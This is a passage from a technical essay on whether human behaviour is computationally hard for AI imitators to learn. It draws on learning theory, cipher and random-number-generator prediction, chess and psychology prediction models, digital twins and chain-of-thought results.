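These results support the argument in two ways. First, people start to fail on problems that are trivially small for a computer, since five variables have only 32 possible settings and six items can be selected in only 64 ways. Second, a general measure that uses no information about the individual predicts fairly well where people will fail, so an imitator could learn to make similar mistakes.

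However, the difficulty of solving a puzzle differs from the difficulty of learning a rule. The participants had to solve a puzzle whose rules they knew, while an imitator of the clerk has to infer an unknown rule from many answers.

### The tractable cognition thesis

Some cognitive scientists argue that people's limited time and memory restrict which cognitive capacities they can have. Iris van Rooij, who later led the work on Dr. Ingenia's problem, set out this view in 2008 as the *tractable cognition thesis*. It defines a cognitive capacity, such as planning a trip or understanding a sentence, as a function from inputs to outputs, and holds that minds can only have capacities whose functions are tractable to compute.

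Proponents of the thesis use it to test psychological theories. Franco and colleagues note that many models of planning, analogy and Bayesian inference require infeasible computations if they are meant to work for every input. If the thesis is true, no such model can be right as it stands. A common reply is that people only approximate the functions these models describe, but van Rooij and others answer that many of these functions are intractable even to approximate.

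An early version of the thesis equated "tractable" with "computable in polynomial time". Van Rooij prefers a looser condition, *fixed-parameter tractability*, in which the running time may grow very fast with some feature of the input as long as that feature stays small in practice. Suppose a host wants to leave at most five people off a list of 100 guests so that no two enemies come. He can pick a pair of enemies, one of whom must stay away, and try leaving out each one in turn. After five choices like this he has at most 32 cases to consider, however long the list is, whereas a list of 100 contains 75 million groups of five.

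If the thesis is true, it explains why a fast program could behave as a person does. But as with the clerk, it might still be impossible to find that program from records of the behaviour. A mind that used ciphers would satisfy the thesis, because ciphers are fast to compute, yet they can be hard to learn from examples. Van Rooij can therefore consistently hold both that human cognition is tractable and that learning it from examples is not.

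### Small rules that are hard to find

The argument that human behaviour is learnable because human cognition is limited works only if the rules people can follow are small enough for a learner to find. Whether they are small enough depends on what "small" means.

The official in the earlier example says yes when an odd number of certain facts about an applicant are true. If he has 100 facts on file and three of them matter, a computer can test all 161,700 possible sets in an instant to find which three he uses. If ten matter, there are 17.3 trillion possible sets, but the official has hardly more to do. He checks his ten facts one by one and only has to remember his place and whether the number of true ones so far is odd or even.

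A person who can hold only three items in working memory can still base a decision on any number of facts by keeping a running total. Even if each decision depended on only three facts, the learner would have to find them, and a document of 100,000 words contains 167 trillion sets of three words.

Constant-depth *threshold circuits* are small in a different way, because signals pass through a fixed number of layers however many inputs there are. Each gate adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches a fixed level, much like a simplified neuron. Kearns and Valiant showed that a fast learner for such circuits would break RSA. Moni Naor and Omer Reingold went further in 1997 by building pseudorandom functions that these circuits can compute, assuming that factoring or a related problem is hard.

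Neurons are slow, so someone who recognises a face in half a second has time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. Those steps can still carry out a complex computation if millions of neurons work in parallel at each one. Zheng and Meister's limit on serial thought doesn't apply to this parallel processing. However, nothing suggests that the brain uses it to compute anything like a cipher, and neural networks have learned to recognise faces very well.

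*Local generators* are small because each output depends on only a few inputs. Oded Goldreich proposed functions of this kind in 2000. In a well-studied version, a person memorises a secret string of bits, and a public list names five of them for each output. The output is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄x₅ mod 2.

If the five bits are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the sum is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, so the output is 0. Anyone who knows the string can work this out in a few seconds. Yet for a long string of n bits, nobody knows a fast way to tell the outputs from coin flips when there are noticeably fewer than n^1.5 of them. With more outputs, algebra succeeds, as it did against Hopper and Blum's protocol without noise, and about 5,050 outputs are enough for 100 bits. Each answer in Blocki's image map likewise uses only five of the memorised digits.

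### Neural networks and sparse parity

The official's rule is a *sparse parity* because it depends on only a few of the visible facts. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether neural networks could learn such rules by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts the network a little after each batch of examples. The inputs were 10, 20 or 30 random bits, and the label was the parity of two, three or four of them.

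All 15 main network designs learned all these rules within 100,000 steps, in at least a fifth of the runs at some learning rate. A small transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, also succeeded if the batches were large enough. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, where k is the number of bits the rule depends on.

In most runs, the network seemed to learn nothing for a long time and then suddenly got everything right. Barak and colleagues showed that it was slowly strengthening its connections to the right bits long before its error rate improved. None of a million runs succeeded early, as some would have if the network had been searching at random.

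These problems were very small. There are only 27,405 ways to choose four bits from 30, and a program could test them all on a few dozen examples almost instantly. On larger problems, the exponent of n was higher. Theoretical results also make a large improvement unlikely. A learner that uses only noisy statistics of the examples needs on the order of nᵏ examples, although about k log n contain enough information to identify the rule.

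Later work has found cheaper ways to train the networks, but it hasn't removed the dependence on k. In 2023, several of the same researchers showed that wider networks need fewer examples, partly because a wide network is more likely to start with a neuron that happens to favour the right bits. Yiwen Kou and colleagues proved in 2024 that a variant of gradient descent can learn a sparse parity from about n^(k−1) examples. For three facts out of 100 that is 10,000 examples, and for ten it is 10¹⁸. (Training data that show the running count after each bit make the task much easier.)

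### Three separate limits

"People are limited" can mean that they do little work for each answer, that they remember little, or that they produce little behaviour. Each limit affects an imitator differently.

Working memory limits how much computation a person can do for each answer. Blum and Vempala allow a person one minute to produce a password, which is time for roughly 60 to 180 steps. They also point out that a person may be able to compute f and g separately but not g(f(x)), because they can't hold the result of f in mind while computing g. This limit is probably the best reason to expect unaided behaviour to be easier to learn than a cipher. AES gets its strength from ten rounds, each of which scrambles the whole result of the previous one, a value as long as a 39-digit number.

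Long-term memory puts only a loose limit on the length of a key. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at full speed, day and night for 100 years, would acquire about 3 × 10¹⁰ bits, or under four gigabytes. A strong cipher needs a key of only 128 bits. The record holder for memorising a pack of cards took in 226 bits in 12.74 seconds and could still recall them five minutes later.

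The limits of human cognition restrict how hard a person's behaviour can be to learn, but they also restrict how many examples an imitator can learn from. At 10 bits a second for 16 hours a day, a person would produce about two gigabytes in 80 years, and real people produce far less. American students in a study published in 2007 spoke about 16,000 words a day, which would come to about 350 million words in 60 years.

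Suppose the official makes 20 decisions a day, 220 days a year, and gets one in ten wrong. The table compares two learners. The first tests every possible set of facts on 200 of his decisions, at 10¹¹ checks a second. The second needs n^(k−1) examples, as in Kou's result.

| Facts that count, out of 100 | Possible sets | Time to test them all | Examples needed for gradient descent | Time the official needs to supply them |
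|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 161,700 | less than a thousandth of a second | 10,000 | 2.3 years |
| 4 | 3.9 million | less than a hundredth of a second | 1 million | 227 years |
| 10 | 17.3 trillion | about 10 hours | 10¹⁸ | 230 trillion years |

If the official's rule used four facts, his whole career would produce too few examples for a neural network trained in the ordinary way, but an exhaustive search could find the rule from two weeks of his work. Even with ten facts, the rule isn't computationally hard to learn in the strict sense, because a feasible learner exists, but an imitator trained by gradient descent would still fail to learn it. If thousands of officials used the same four facts, their combined records would be enough for the network too.

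With paper, computers and institutions, people are no longer limited by their working memory or by how long a key they can memorize. A clerk with a pencil can write down the result of each round of a cipher before starting the next, and he can keep the key in a drawer. An insurance company's prices may depend on thousands of calculations and on files that no employee has read. The letter telling a customer his new premium is ordinary human writing, but the limits of the writer's mind don't affect how hard the premium is to predict.

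## What trained imitators have and have not learned

One can train an imitator on a large record of what people did and test how well it predicts behaviour it was not trained on, instead of reasoning from the limits of the brain. Engineers have done this with a large share of all published text, and their results are the best evidence that most human behaviour is learnable in practice.

In 2020 Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-3, a network trained only to predict text, could translate, answer questions and do some arithmetic. When first shown solved examples, it got every two-digit addition in the test right and 80% of the three-digit ones. The researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit sums and found only 17, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. Theory had given little reason to expect these results. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed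 in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network of three neurons can fit a given set of examples. Kearns and Valiant's work implies that some rules a small network can compute are infeasible to learn by any method.

GPT-3 doesn't contradict the theorems, because they concern the worst case. But its success suggests that ordinary text is mostly not the worst case.

### Choices in psychology experiments

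In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to people's choices. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10.7 million choices, and wrote out each session in plain English. They then trained an add-on for Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict what each participant chose. The add-on had 0.15% as many parameters as the model, and training took five days on one graphics processor.

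Centaur's developers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. On these people's choices, Centaur had an average loss of 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the add-on and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for each experiment. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, they equal 0.63, 0.84 and 0.81 bits. Centaur predicted choices better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. Llama did nearly as well as the psychologists' models without any special training, though its training data may have included descriptions of some of the experiments.

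Centaur also did well on experiments that weren't in its training data. One was a familiar task with a new story, in which magic carpets replaced spaceships. Centaur's loss was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the psychologists' model. In another, people chose repeatedly among three options with unknown payoffs. Centaur's loss was 0.42, while the psychologists' model's was 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 from guessing uniformly.

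The result on logical reasoning is less impressive. Centaur had a loss of 1.65 on questions based on the American law school admission test, compared with 1.92 for Llama. That test offers five answers to each question. If the experiment did too, giving each answer equal probability would have produced a loss of 1.61, slightly lower than Centaur's.

Critics have mostly attacked the claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about this claim, which depends on the idea that a model that reproduces behaviour must share some of the mechanisms behind it. In 2025, Wei Liu and Nai Ding tested whether Centaur understands its tasks by replacing the instructions of several tasks with an order to pick a particular option. Centaur often still chose what the original participants had chosen. It had apparently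 learned patterns in the answers that predict people's choices well whether or not it understands the task.

This matters less for imitation than for psychology, since an imitator only has to predict the choices. But it limits how far the result extends, because such patterns may not hold outside the laboratory. Experimenters also design their tasks to be simple, so that a few factors explain most of the choices. A rule that combined ten facts would be unlikely to appear in such tasks.

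### Chess moves

Chess players make harder decisions, and the game record shows the whole board. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced Maia, a set of networks that predict the move a human of a given strength will play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, Maia-3, which was trained on fast online games from January 2023 to July 2025 and tested on 884,049 positions from 2022 games. The test excludes the first ten moves of each game, which a model can easily memorise, and all positions after a player's clock first fell below 30 seconds.

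| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier moves or positions | Searches ahead | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia | 92 million | no | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | yes | no | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | yes | no | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest | 5 million | yes | no | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest | 79 million | yes | no | 57.1% |

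A typical chess position has at least 20 legal moves, so random guessing would be right at most about one time in 20. GPT-3.5, a general language model, predicted human moves better than the first two versions of Maia, although it had the advantage of being given the earlier moves.

No model could predict 100% of moves, because players of the same strength make different moves in the same position. Nobody knows the highest possible accuracy, but some of these comparisons show where part of the error comes from.

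Some of the difficulty in predicting human chess moves came from missing information. Earlier positions hardly affect which move is best, but they can show what a player is planning. Monroe and colleagues found that Maia-3 was substantially more accurate when it was given seven earlier positions instead of none, but increasing the number to 31 brought no significant further gain.

The model also lacks information about who is playing. *Matilda* (2026) summarises work in which further training on one player's games raised Maia's accuracy for that player by four or five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the further training didn't help and often made the model less accurate. A later method, Maia4All, starts from similar players that the model already knows and needs only about 20 games. Much of the earlier need for data therefore came from the learning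 method rather than from any difficulty in learning how the players behave.

A small part of the error came from limited computation. In 2022 Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues combined an imitation network with a search through possible continuations in chess and Go. They penalised the search for departing too far from the moves the network predicted a human would make. The combination played more strongly than the network alone and predicted human moves slightly better. People look ahead too, so a predictor that searches can find moves that players found by calculation.

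Search adds computation but no facts about the player or the position, so whatever it gains must have been excess loss. This is a rare case in which an experiment separates excess loss from randomness in real human behaviour. However, the gain is small, only 0.2 percentage points for Allie. Maia-3 then did better than Allie without using search, so this excess loss probably wasn't very hard to remove.

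### Twins of particular people

A *digital twin* is a language model that answers questions as a particular person would, using what that person has said before. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reviews two well-known attempts. In 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model interviews and surveys from each of their participants. The twins reproduced people's answers to other questions 86% as consistently as the people did when asked again later. A second project, Twin-2K-500, collected more than 500 answers from each person. Its basic twins were 71.7% accurate. That was 87.7% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers, which implies a human rate of about 82%.

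People's consistency isn't a ceiling on prediction, so we can't conclude that the twins achieved almost nine-tenths of what is possible. Suppose someone answers "yes" with probability 0.8 each time, independently. She agrees with her earlier answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a predictor that always guesses "yes" is right 80% of the time. If she instead gives the same answer every time, for a reason she has never mentioned, her consistency is 100%, but even a learner with unlimited computing power might do no better than chance.

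A twin can also score well even if it has learned little about its person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compares people from the Twin-2K-500 panel with their twins in 19 new studies. One of its measures is accuracy, which is 100% minus the average distance between the two answers as a percentage of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 83%. But if people's answers are spread evenly over this scale, a twin that always answers 4 has an average accuracy of 71%. Correlation is a stricter test because a twin can't score well on it by always giving the same answer. The average correlation between people and their twins was only about 0.2.

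*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem when models predicted people's personality questionnaire scores from text those people had written. Many of the models had low average errors because they predicted scores close to a typical person's. GPT-4 showed the most convincing signs of using the text to tell people apart, but only for some traits.

Twins therefore imitate individuals much less well than the headline figures suggest. Missing information is a simpler explanation for this than computational hardness, so it isn't evidence of hardness. At two bits each, 500 answers contain only about 1,000 bits about a person's whole life. Someone may reject a new product because of a bad experience that none of the 500 questions covered.

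### Systems with known weaknesses

In studies of people, nobody knows what rules the imitator should have found. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the sequences they train networks on, often with random-number generators from ordinary software. These generators pass many statistical tests, but most aren't pseudorandom in the strict sense, because a fast algorithm can predict their output. Many ciphers are weak in a similar way.

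| System | Size of the secret | What is enough to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear congruential generator with known modulus 2³² | 93 bits | Three outputs in a row and some algebra |
| Mersenne Twister | 19,937 bits | 624 outputs |
| NumPy's default generator | at least 128 bits | 64 outputs and up to 20,000 processor-hours |
| Substitution cipher on 26 letters | 88 bits | A few lines of ciphertext |
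| Vigenère cipher with an eight-letter keyword | 38 bits | One message together with its ciphertext |
| AES | 128 bits | Nobody knows a feasible method |

The figure for the Mersenne Twister comes from *Software Platform for Hybrid Pseudo-Random Sequence Generation and Predictability Analysis* (2026). Charles Bouillaguet and colleagues developed the attack on the generator in NumPy, a popular programming library, in 2020. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the generator's design and its multiplier.

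The length of a system's secret is a poor guide to how hard the system is to learn. The Mersenne Twister's secret is 156 times as long as the AES key, but its output is easier to predict because each new number depends on only three earlier states, in a way that algebra can undo. Conventional programs can already predict the first five systems, so a network's success at learning any of them is no evidence that it could learn AES.

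### Predicting random-number generators

A *linear congruential generator* multiplies the last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by m. With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 1, it produces

1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6

and then repeats. The sequence looks irregular, but odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 go 1, 0, 3, 2 over and over. In binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the last two digits every four steps, and so on. Anyone who knows m can also find the rule from the first three numbers. The first two steps are 7 and 3, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3, which gives a = 5, and then c = 8 − 5 = 3.

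Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, trained transformers on many such sequences and tested them on values of a and c not seen in training. With a fixed modulus, the networks learned to predict sequences perfectly for moduli up to 2³², given enough of each sequence. They succeeded only up to 2¹⁶ when the modulus was unfamiliar.

In the same study, a small network predicted the next number by looking back a power of two steps, copying the final binary digits that had repeated, and using them to help work out the rest. Its accuracy therefore rose in steps, after 2, 4, 8, 16 numbers and so on, much like learning a staircase function. The number of outputs the network needs grows roughly as the fourth root of m, while the algebra always needs three.

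NumPy's generator hides this pattern. It updates an internal number in the same way, but scrambles the digits and outputs only half of them. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained networks on small versions of this design, with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²². The networks learned these too, without being told the design. They also learned to predict a simpler generator that outputs one bit of a 16-bit state at a time, reaching 95% accuracy by the 256th bit.

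But the networks now needed to see about √m/2 outputs to reach 90% accuracy, or 1,024 outputs for the largest modulus. From 2²⁰ upwards, they also needed help in training. A network trained from scratch at 2²⁰ was right only 4% of the time after 75,000 training steps, while one that had first learned a version with a smaller modulus did far better. Researchers can supply easier versions of a generator, but a record of human behaviour may not contain easier versions of every rule that people follow.

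The real NumPy generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the same growth continued that far, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs, which would take 292 years to produce at a billion a second. This extrapolation is too long to serve as a forecast. The attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues needs only 64 outputs, or 512 bytes. So ordinary training may fail where another feasible method works, as with the official whose verdict depended on four facts.

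*Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (Li and Zeng, 2025) proves that a transformer that writes out intermediate steps can simulate both linear congruential generators and the Mersenne Twister. As with AES, the existence of such a network does not show that training would find it from examples. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work, and nobody appears to have trained a network that predicts one at full strength.

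### Reading ciphers without the key

A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another, always in the same way. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but common letters stay common and short words stay short, so a solver can find the key a few letters at a time. Shen and Smith (2025), in *ALICE*, trained a transformer to solve these puzzles on English quotations. It needed only about 1,500 keys in training to learn a method that works on new ones. It got 0.06% of characters wrong on texts of more than 128 characters, and 1.09% on shorter ones.

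ALICE's errors on very short texts come from missing information. The key contains 88 bits, and each letter of English ciphertext supplies roughly three bits of evidence about it, so a text needs nearly 30 letters before only one sensible reading remains. ALICE often made five or more errors on texts shorter than 30 characters and improved rapidly on longer ones. A learner with unlimited computing power would also have failed on many of the short texts. Nobody can do the same calculation to find out whether errors in predicting chess players or survey answers come from missing information.

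General language models did surprisingly badly on weak ciphers until recently. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models from 2024 and early 2025 on decrypting 2,358 messages in nine simple ciphers. The models saw three messages with their ciphertexts and had to decrypt a new one without mistakes. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decrypted 45% of the messages. On the Vigenère cipher, which shifts each letter by an amount set by a repeating keyword, the best score was 7%.

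These failures can't be due to computational hardness, because simple subtraction recovers the keyword from any of the three solved examples. With the keyword DOG, for example, CAT becomes FOZ, and subtracting CAT from FOZ letter by letter gives back DOG. The models apparently relied too much on guessing likely words. When the researchers added noise to 40 of the most predictable messages, Claude's score on them fell from 59% to 25%.

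Some weaknesses remained in later models. In a test described in Rashid (2026), GPT-5.1 had to undo a substitution cipher without knowing the original language. When the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English and failed. But Antal, Pavuk and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT could solve selected simple ciphers from old postcards. Conventional programs have also solved harder historical ciphers, in which several symbols can stand for one letter, including the Zodiac killer's 408-symbol message (*Attention-Augmented LSTMs for Automatic Homophonic Ciphertext Decipherment*, 2026).

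The most striking success was solving a puzzle that had been open for about 370 years. The Scottish writer Sir Thomas Urquhart ended a 1653 book with two lines of 32 numbers each. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that the model solved the puzzle in 44 minutes. Just before the numbers, the book lists 32 numbered wishes. Each number in a line gives the position of a word in the corresponding wish, so if the first number is 5, the reader takes the first letter of the fifth word of the first wish. The letters spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II, which suits Urquhart's politics and is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

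Anyone with the book can decrypt this cipher in a few minutes by counting words, but without the book it is almost a one-time pad, because each number in a line refers to a different passage. Earlier solvers had looked for the key in the wrong place. A problem can therefore stay unsolved for centuries without being computationally hard, and Jaff says the model did no extraordinary cryptanalysis.

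Current models can also attack some modern cryptographic systems. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) tested five models on 191 tasks, mostly involving systems that had competed to become American government standards. According to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026), the models broke 65% to 86% of the systems with known practical attacks. They also broke between six and 12 full-strength systems with no known practical attack. For one of these, the encryption scheme SpoC, two models independently found a way to recover the whole key.

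The attack on SpoC is a reason not to treat "nobody has broken it" as proof of hardness. But SpoC never became a standard, and the attack uses queries the attacker chooses, whereas an imitator has to learn from whatever the record contains. The main standards have held up. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used a Claude model to find flaws in a weakened version of AES and in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. Anthropic says neither result has any practical effect on today's computer systems.

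### Imitation or practice

Not all results like these are evidence about imitation, because developers now train frontier models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. A model can learn to decipher messages this way even if predicting human text would never have taught it to.

CipherBank tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1, a model DeepSeek built by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. V3 solved 9.9% of the cipher problems and R1 solved 25.9%. When the researchers told the models which cipher they were facing, R1's score rose by another 32 points. The comparison between the models is rough, because V3 also had some reinforcement learning and R1 writes much longer working before it answers. But it suggests that a good part of R1's improvement over V3 came from practice on problems with checkable answers.

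Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs in the world, learned by playing against itself. Its success shows that a program can learn excellent moves with a feasible amount of computation, but it doesn't show that a program could have learned them from records of human games.

A system's success through practice can show that a behaviour isn't computationally hard to learn, but not that imitation alone would have learned it. For example, if a feasible system breaks a cipher from a certain set of messages, by whatever means, then the cipher wasn't computationally hard to learn from those messages. A system trained only to predict the messages might still have failed to break it. GPT-3 and the Maia models are better evidence of what imitation alone can learn, because their developers trained them only to predict what people had written or played.

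### What an average loss leaves open

A test measures an imitator's total loss, but not how much of that loss exceeds the true entropy of human behaviour. Nobody knows that entropy, so each measured loss is only an upper limit on it. Better predictors keep lowering this limit. Psychologists could reasonably have attributed their own models' loss of 0.81 bits per choice to human randomness, until Centaur reduced it by nearly a quarter.

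A loss that stops falling doesn't reveal the entropy either. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the losses of more than 400 language models to a formula with one term that shrinks as the models grow, one that shrinks as the data grow, and a constant of 1.69 nats (2.4 bits) per token, which is a word or part of one. They interpreted the constant as the entropy of text, but it is only the loss that this kind of network seems to approach with more data and parameters. Feasible models can't predict the output of a good cipher better than chance, so any encrypted passages in the data would count towards the constant at their full length in bits, although their true entropy may be much lower.

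Average accuracy can also completely hide a small part of behaviour that is hard to learn. Suppose one chess move in 2,000 followed a rule that depends on a secret key. That would affect about 440 of the positions in Maia-3's test, and failing on all of them would lower its accuracy by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is less than the margin of error of 0.1 points.

In Centaur's experiments, computational hardness can account for at most 0.63 bits per choice, because that is the model's total loss. This limit is very loose. The loss would be the same if 63% of the choices were keyed bits, each adding a full bit, and the other 37% were perfectly predictable. Nobody believes this about people in a laboratory, but that judgement rests on what we know about people, not on the model's loss.

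## What the imitator observes and whom it must match

People who disagree about whether human behaviour is hard to learn often have different tasks in mind, so both sides could be right. Someone who says that no feasible imitator could replace the clerk is thinking of one that sees only his messages and ciphertexts and has to produce what this particular clerk would write next. Someone who says people are easy to imitate is probably thinking of a model that has read textbooks and manuals and has to write as some person might.

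The same behaviour can be infeasible for an imitator to learn with one kind of access and trivial with another. The imitator may see only people's answers, or also the *intermediate steps* they took between question and answer. It may be able to choose its own questions, or somebody may tell it the key.

### The official's margin notes

The official from the earlier sections has 100 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and says yes when an odd number of ten particular facts are true. He gets one verdict in ten wrong, and we can suppose he does so by ticking the wrong box at the end. An imitator that sees only the facts and the verdicts has to search 17.3 trillion sets of ten facts.

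Now suppose he keeps a running count in the margin. After each relevant fact he writes 1 if the number of true ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. If the first four relevant facts are true, false, true and true, he writes 1, 1, 0, 1. A learner can use these notes as follows:

1. It compares the first margin digit with each of the 100 facts across past files. The fact that is true exactly when the digit is 1 is the first one he uses.
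2. The margin digit changes between the first and second notes only if the second relevant fact is true. The learner therefore looks for a fact that is true exactly when the digit changes.
3. It does the same for every later digit.

Each step depends on two bits, the previous digit and one new fact. Finding all ten facts takes at most 955 comparisons, as it did with the staircase score. The official completes 20 files in a day, and these are almost always enough, because an irrelevant fact has only a one-in-a-million chance of fitting them all.

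The notes help even if they contain mistakes. Suppose he slips at one step in ten and carries on from the wrong count. After ten steps, his slips have accumulated and his verdict is right only 55% of the time. But each digit still follows correctly from the one before it 90% of the time, regardless of earlier slips. An irrelevant fact fits only half the time, so about 100 files are enough.

### What the theorems add

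In 1988, Ronald Rivest and Robert Sloan proposed learning a complicated rule through its simpler parts. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that this approach works for neural networks. The task is to compute the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. The intermediate steps combine the relevant bits in pairs, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. A simple network trained with these steps learns the rule in a polynomial number of updates. Without them, gradient descent on the full data stays close to chance unless it makes exponentially many updates. In their experiments, a standard transformer easily learned the 32-bit version with the steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than two million updates.

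The theorem applies to far more than parity. Any computation that takes polynomial time can be laid out as a circuit of simple gates, and writing down the output of every gate produces working in which each step depends on only a few earlier ones. Wies and colleagues prove that a network can learn any such function from complete working, including functions that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no feasible learner can learn from answers alone.

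The clerk's cipher, AES, begins by adding the key to the message, bit by bit, modulo 2. If the clerk wrote down the result of this step, a learner could subtract the message and read off the key, which no feasible amount of computation can recover from his ciphertexts.

After training, the imitator has to rely on its own steps, so an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Wies and colleagues show that this problem is modest, because the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the chances of error at each step when all the earlier steps are correct. With ten steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each, the chance of a wrong final answer is at most 1%.

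*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) explains how gradient descent finds the steps. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, multiplying the result of a two-bit step by its two inputs always gives +1. With any wrong pair of inputs, the product is −1 about as often as +1, so it averages nearly zero. In the paper's one-layer transformer, this difference appears in the first gradient, so a single update can teach the network every step. This update needs slightly more examples than the square of the number of input bits.

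They tested this with 64 input bits and 100,000 examples. When 32 of the bits were relevant, a network trained only on answers never did better than guessing, while one that saw the correct steps solved the problem. A network that had to build on its own steps during training also failed, until the researchers added a filter that blocked each stage until the network had solved the one before it. (*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, from 2026, derives a similar advantage for parity over all the input bits.)

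However, these examples contained no noise, and Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination can then find the rule from the answers alone. Learning without the steps therefore failed because of gradient descent, not because the problem was computationally hard in the strict sense. The cryptographic results are better evidence that showing intermediate steps can make a computationally hard problem feasible.

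*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) shows that seeing the working can make a rule computationally feasible to learn, even when the answers alone contain enough information. In its model, one fixed rule chooses every symbol of the working and the answer. If there are N possible rules, a learner with unlimited computation needs a number of examples proportional to log N, whether it sees the working or only the answers. A learner with feasible computation that sees the working can also find the rule, provided that single steps are easy to fit. But for some very simple classes of rules, no such learner can succeed from the answers alone, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

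Seeing the working behind each verdict can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose two candidate rules give different verdicts on one file in 1,000 but different margin notes on half the files. A learner needs about 1,000 files to tell the rules apart by their verdicts, but only a few if it uses the notes. *CoT Information* (2025) gives a general measure of this advantage.

### How much working is enough

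*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that even linear predictors, which score each possible next symbol by adding up weighted inputs, can learn any efficiently computable function if the training examples include suitable intermediate steps. Malach also trained a simple network to multiply four-digit numbers by showing it every line of the calculation. It got 96.9% of the products exactly right, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4, a far more powerful model that hadn't had this training.

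But he warns that the difficulty hasn't vanished, since records with so much detail "might be costly, or even impossible" to obtain. He calls the number of intermediate symbols that a learner needs the *length complexity* of the task. If the official writes fewer notes, the learner has to find more facts at once:

| When he notes the count | Notes per file | Sets of facts to test |
|---|---|---|
| After every relevant fact | 10 | 955 |
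| After every second one | 5 | 22,820 |
| After every fifth one | 2 | 133 million |
| Only at the end | 1 | 17.3 trillion |

A computer could do the tests in any of the first three rows in about a second, so two notes per file are enough to make this rule easy to learn. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) uses the same effect in training by revealing part of the working, which turns a three-bit parity into an easier two-bit one.

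Notes can be shorter still if somebody chooses to write the right ones. The official could write the number of true facts in binary, starting with the highest digit. If seven are true, he writes 0111, and the last digit is the parity. A linear predictor can calculate each digit from the facts and the digits before it, and n facts need only about log n digits.

The imitator doesn't always need to write out the steps itself. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), networks failed to learn noisy parity when trained on it directly, but succeeded when they first received the running parities as hints and then learned to do without them. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies transformers whose training removes the steps in stages. An imitator could therefore learn long division from textbooks and then imitate an accountant who gives only the answer.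 But these experiments used a careful sequence of lessons, which a record of human behaviour may not contain.

### Working from several people

An imitator trained on text sees the work of many people, who may use different methods. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* that pooling correct working from different people can make learning hard again.

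Suppose two people always reach the same answers by different methods, and each handles different questions. The record says who solved each one. A learner can imitate each person on the kind of question that person handled, but when a new question arrives, it doesn't know which of its two imitations to trust. If the division of the questions is itself hard to learn, no feasible learner may be able to predict the answers, even though the complete working of either person would have made it easy. The proof assumes either that certain problems about lattices are hard even for quantum computers or that local generators like Goldreich's are secure. (The learner could still offer both candidate answers, and one of them would usually be right.)

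The result holds only if no feasible learner can predict who answers which question. In most offices this is obvious, because one person does the tax returns and another does the payroll. It isn't always so clear in data for language models. Joshi and colleagues give the example of MathInstruct, a training set assembled from 13 sources, in which similar questions can have worked solutions in different styles. They also show that the problem disappears if the learner can choose the questions each person works through. The number of solutions it needs from each person then doesn't depend on how accurate it has to be.

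### Choosing the questions

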